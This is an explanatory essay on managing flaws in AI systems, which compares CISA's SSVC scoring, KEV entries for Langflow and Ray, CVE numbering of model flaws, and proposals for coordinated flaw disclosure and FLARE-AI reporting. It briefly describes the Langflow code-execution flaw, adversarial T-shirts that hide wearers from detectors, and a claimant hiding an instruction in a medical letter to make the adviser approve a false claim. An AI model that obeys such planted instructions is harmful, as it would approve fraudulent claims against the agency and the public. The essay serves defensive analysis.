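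CISA's published version of SSVC uses four questions to assess a vulnerability. The first is whether there are known attacks, a public demonstration or neither. The second is whether an attacker could reliably automate the attack, from finding a target to breaking in. The third is whether the technical impact is "total", meaning the attacker gains full control of the software or sees everything in it, or "partial", meaning anything less. The fourth is how important the system is to the organisation's mission and how much the public would be harmed if it failed, which are combined into a single rating of low, medium or high.

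Each combination of answers leads to one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means also watching closely for changes. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual. "Act" means involving the agency's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

| Finding | Exploitation | Automatable? | Technical impact | Mission and well-being | Decision now | Decision if attacks begin |
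|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public server | Demonstration | Yes | Total | Low | Track | Attend |
| Internal adviser | Demonstration | No | Total | High | Attend | Act |
| Dose error | Demonstration | No | Partial | High | Track* | Attend |

Gazlay's rule of thumb would put the public server ahead of the internal adviser, while CISA's table puts the adviser first, both before and after attacks begin. This is mainly because the table has no separate question about exposure, which matters only indirectly, through automation. An attacker can scan the internet for the public server but has to enter the agency's network before looking for the adviser. Mission counts for much more, since the adviser helps decide who receives a disability payment, while the public server gives out opening hours.

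Using CISA's own data would widen the gap between the two approaches. The agency publishes one answer on automation for each CVE, regardless of which network a server is on. If the imaginary agency copied that answer, both servers would get a "yes" and the adviser would still do better. The CERT Coordination Center, where SSVC began, has another version for organisations that install patches, which takes into account how exposed a system is.

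The right order depends on what the public server holds. Attackers would probably find that server first. If it holds only opening hours, the agency could accept the risk for a few days and protect the adviser. But a gateway often stores keys to other systems, as LiteLLM's users discovered. If the public server had a password for the claims database, its mission value would no longer be low. It would then receive the same decisions as the adviser, and its exposure would be a good reason to repair it first. An agency that scores a server only by its visible purpose will overlook the stored password.

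CISA's table ranks the dose error too low. The technical impact is partial because the nurse's question gives nobody control of the software, and an attacker could not automate the error because it requires a nurse to ask about a dose. The resulting decision, "Track*", would let the agency wait for the next routine update while nurses received advice that could kill someone. If the error injured a patient, the exploitation rating might not change, since the nurse was not attacking anything. Even if the agency counted the injury under "known attacks", the decision would rise only to "Attend".

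The agency should instead stop the adviser from answering dosing questions that day and warn every nurse who uses it. SSVC works poorly here because its questions are about what an attacker can do, and the dose error can happen without one.

### AI software in the KEV catalog

Gazlay's second priority is flaws that attackers have used, which CISA lists in its KEV catalog. An early AI entry was CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications by connecting components on a screen. CISA added the flaw on 5 May 2025 and gave federal civilian agencies three weeks to deal with it.

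Langflow had a feature that checked users' Python code for mistakes, and it did not require a login. Langflow ran part of the code while checking it. When Python defines a function, it immediately evaluates any default values in the definition, so an attacker could put a command there, submit the code for checking and run the command on Langflow's server. Version 1.3.0 added a login requirement.

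| Software | Entry | What an attacker could do | Does it concern a model's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | CVE-2025-3248 | Run code on the server without logging in | No |
| Ray | CVE-2025-62593 | Run code on a machine with Ray | No |

The count of two is incomplete. The catalog has no category for AI, so anyone compiling a list has to recognise the products by name, and AI systems also depend on operating systems and web servers that have listed flaws. Both entries are ordinary software vulnerabilities in AI tools. If the imaginary agency's adviser used Langflow, its entry in the catalog would be a very good reason to update Langflow quickly.

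The dose error could not currently appear in the catalog, however many patients it harmed, because CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy.

### Which model errors get a CVE number

If a nurse asks the adviser about a dose and it answers wrongly, that is a model flaw, but it probably violates no security policy. She used the adviser as the agency intended and did not get past a login, read anyone else's records or stop the server. The developer could therefore reasonably refuse to assign a CVE number.

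Suppose instead that a claimant hides an instruction in a medical letter, and the adviser follows it and recommends approving a false claim. The model misreads text in both cases, but this flaw has a much stronger case for being a vulnerability because an outsider controls the result, as with a trigger planted in a model's weights.

Past decisions about CVE numbers have not followed a consistent rule. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) compares several cases. A flaw in an email filter from the security company Proofpoint received a CVE number because outsiders could use the filter's scores to build a copy of its model. Researchers found a way past a malware detector from Cylance, another security company. The CERT Coordination Center published a note about that flaw, but the flaw received no CVE number.

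A flaw in Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by recognising its owner, did receive a CVE identifier, CVE-2019-8760. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that Apple fixed it by improving the machine-learning models. A wrong answer from Face ID can let a stranger into the phone, so the link to security is obvious. The link was nearly as obvious for Cylance's detector, which did not receive an identifier. This suggests that the outcome depends partly on who handles the report.

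Spring and colleagues explain that when US government rules require federal agencies to fix known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which lists only flaws with CVE numbers. A team that measures its success by clearing that list has no formal reason to work on the dose error.

### What would happen if models had CVE numbers

Spring and colleagues at the CERT Coordination Center and its parent institute asked what would change if machine-learning flaws routinely received CVE numbers. They followed a hypothetical CVE number through each stage of vulnerability management, from discovery to response, first for a training method and then for a finished model.

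The training method was gradient descent, the subject of the center's earlier warning about altered inputs. The flaw appeared to qualify for a CVE number under the rules of the time. Those rules called for a single number when nobody could use a specification safely, and there was no known safe way to train a model with gradient descent. But several of the center's own analysts considered the flaw a general type of weakness, like "buffer overflow", and wanted to put it in the separate catalogue of such types.

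Scoring severity was another problem. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, and gradient descent has so many uses that the worst case is extreme. An attacker might make a self-driving car crash by acting over a network, with no password and no help from a user. Even with no effect on confidentiality, the score came to 10.0, the maximum. Spring and colleagues doubted that this was sensible and thought SSVC would be easier to adapt. Spring had helped to create SSVC, so the preference is not surprising, but the criticism of CVSS is sound, because a score that is the same for a car and a film recommender does not help anyone decide which to fix first.

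The finished models were two widely used programs for detecting people in images. Researchers had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from both. Numbering a finished model is more useful than numbering a training method, because someone can say which version has the flaw and suggest specific defences. For example, a site that uses one of these programs for security could switch to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt.

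It would also create many records. All trained models at the time were vulnerable to an attacker who knew their defences, so every new model would have had an open CVE with no fix. Spring and colleagues expected no more than several hundred such records a year, which now looks too low given the millions of models on Hugging Face. They also worried that researchers might stop sharing their models if a CVE number looked like a black mark.

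A CVE number for the dose error would help the imaginary agency only if its records named the exact model behind the adviser. Spring and colleagues found that organisations often did not list models among their assets, and they doubted that a simple scan could detect a flawed one. Hosted models are even harder to track because a provider can replace them without notice. The CVE number might also circulate among security teams without reaching any nurses.

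The paper made no recommendation for or against the numbers. According to the paper, their main benefit would be to start conversations between machine-learning researchers, who usually published attacks without warning anyone, and security teams, who expected advance notice. This is a modest benefit for the work involved.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues propose a separate system for machine-learning problems. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". A valid flaw would not have to involve an attacker or a security breach, so the dose error would qualify if the developer had offered the adviser for medical questions.

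They give two reasons for treating models differently from other software. First, many complaints about models, such as bias against one group of people, do not concern security. Second, users expect a model to make some mistakes, so one bad answer may not reveal a flaw. For example, a report that a spam filter missed one email is nearly useless, but a report of a simple way to get any email past the filter is valuable. However, some mistakes are too serious to accept even once.

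The dose error shows how a reporter could tell a flaw from an isolated mistake. Suppose the adviser normally gets one dose in 1,000 wrong. A nurse who sees one wrong dose cannot tell whether the abbreviation "mcg" contributed to it. If she asks 20 questions that use "mcg", the chance of getting two or more wrong doses at the normal error rate is only about 1 in 5,000. Even two wrong doses would therefore suggest a flaw, and 18 would leave little doubt.

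The proposed system has four main parts:

1. Developers would extend the model card, a document that describes a model, to state in detail what the model is for and what it is not for.
2. The stated scope would expand to include common uses that the developer had not foreseen.
3. An independent panel would settle disputes between people who report flaws and developers.
4. Automated checks would help to reproduce a reported problem.

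Without the second part, a developer could avoid responsibility by writing "not for medical use" on the model card and rejecting every report about a wrong dose. That would be unsatisfactory because people also use general-purpose tools for clinical work. VA's chat tools are general-purpose products, yet more than half of the prompts in the sharing application were clinical. If scope followed common use, the developer could no longer ignore such reports, though it could still reply, sometimes correctly, that the agency had chosen an unsuitable tool.

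An independent panel might also have helped with Ray. Whether Ray had a vulnerability depended largely on how its own developers described safe use. Someone would have to pay the panel and persuade developers to accept its rulings. In 2024 the proposal had not yet had a real trial. The panel would also have to reproduce problems, which may be difficult if a hosted model has changed by the time the panel tests it.

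### One form and separate decisions

A nurse who notices the dose error may not know whether to call it a vulnerability, an incident or a flaw. She might tell the patient safety office, the model's developer or the security team, and the report may go no further. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by comparing 12 existing systems for reporting problems with AI.

The 12 systems differed greatly in the reports they accepted and the information they collected. OpenAI's form for security researchers had 7 fields, while one run by MITRE had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues also found that most forms collected the model's name but not its exact version or how the user had accessed it. Developers need those details because the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product.

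Their solution, FLARE-AI, is a single open-source form for reporting flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents. It begins with a few questions to classify the report, then shows only the fields that apply. Only six fields are required. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once.

Longpre and colleagues also define a flaw more broadly than Cattell and colleagues. They start from the CERT Coordination Center's definition of a vulnerability and extend it from security policies to policies on safety and other undesirable effects. The dose error would count as a flaw even if the model card did not mention medicine, because the agency's own policy presumably forbids lethal advice.

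FLARE-AI has a good chance of adoption, since people from CERT, Google and Hugging Face helped to write the paper and its authors consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. But the same people have an interest in its success. An easy form may still lead to reports that nobody acts on, since FLARE-AI does not oblige anyone to repair a flaw. Sending one report to many recipients also risks a leak.

A shared form is still the right place to start, because the person who reports a problem often cannot classify it. A nurse might report that the adviser approved a claim for no apparent reason. Only an investigation would show whether the model had made a mistake or the claimant had hidden an instruction for the model in a letter.

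After that, the two kinds of problem need different treatment, most importantly over secrecy. An embargo on the gateway flaw protects the agency until there is a patch. But the agency should tell nurses about the dose error at once, because patients would be in danger if nurses kept trusting the adviser while the developer worked on a better model.

Judging these flaws also requires different skills. A security engineer can judge whether the gateway flaw gives an attacker full control, but a pharmacist should judge how dangerous a wrong dose is. The gateway needs a patch, and one test can show that the attack no longer works. Retraining a model, by contrast, may reduce an error without removing it and may introduce others, so the agency would have to repeat its earlier tests and decide what error rate it could accept. Protecting the adviser's data, as OpenPcc tries to do, would not make its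 answers more accurate.

Both teams will need to act on some reports. If a hidden instruction can change a recommendation, the security team should look for claimants who have used it, and the benefits staff should review the claims they approved. The agency therefore needs one record of each such report that both teams can see, even though each team makes its own decisions.

### How medical devices differ

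Makers of medical devices already have duties of both kinds. Cattell and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires these companies to run coordinated disclosure programmes. Since 2023, a company that wants to sell a device with software and an internet connection has also been legally required to give the FDA a software bill of materials and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

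Separate FDA rules cover harm, whatever the cause. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to contribute to one if it happened again. If an error made an infusion pump swap micrograms and milligrams, its maker would have to tell the FDA even if no attacker was involved and the error had no CVE number.

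These rules took a long time to develop. Spring and colleagues described the progress as uneven, helped by regulation and by an organisation through which health companies share security information. They thought people working in machine learning could learn from this history, but doubted that regulation would suit every field.

A chat tool may fall outside the FDA's rules even when doctors use it for medical work. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. US law also excludes some software that advises clinicians if they can independently review the reasons for its advice. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant without promoting it for diagnosis or treatment will probably not have to report a wrong dose to the FDA.

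OMB's definition of high-impact AI, by contrast, depends on how an agency uses the output, so it could cover a general-purpose tool that the FDA's rules miss, but only if the agency applies the label. VA's decision about its chat tools matters in practice because the label would bring testing and monitoring that no device regulator is likely to require.

Hospitals can also use a faulty pump's model and serial number to find out which patients it treated. The imaginary agency would need a similar way to trace the dose error. Blocking the bad answers would protect future patients, but staff would still have to find the people whose nurses had already followed the advice. They could do so only if the agency had kept each of the adviser's answers, recorded the model version that produced it, and linked it to the claim.
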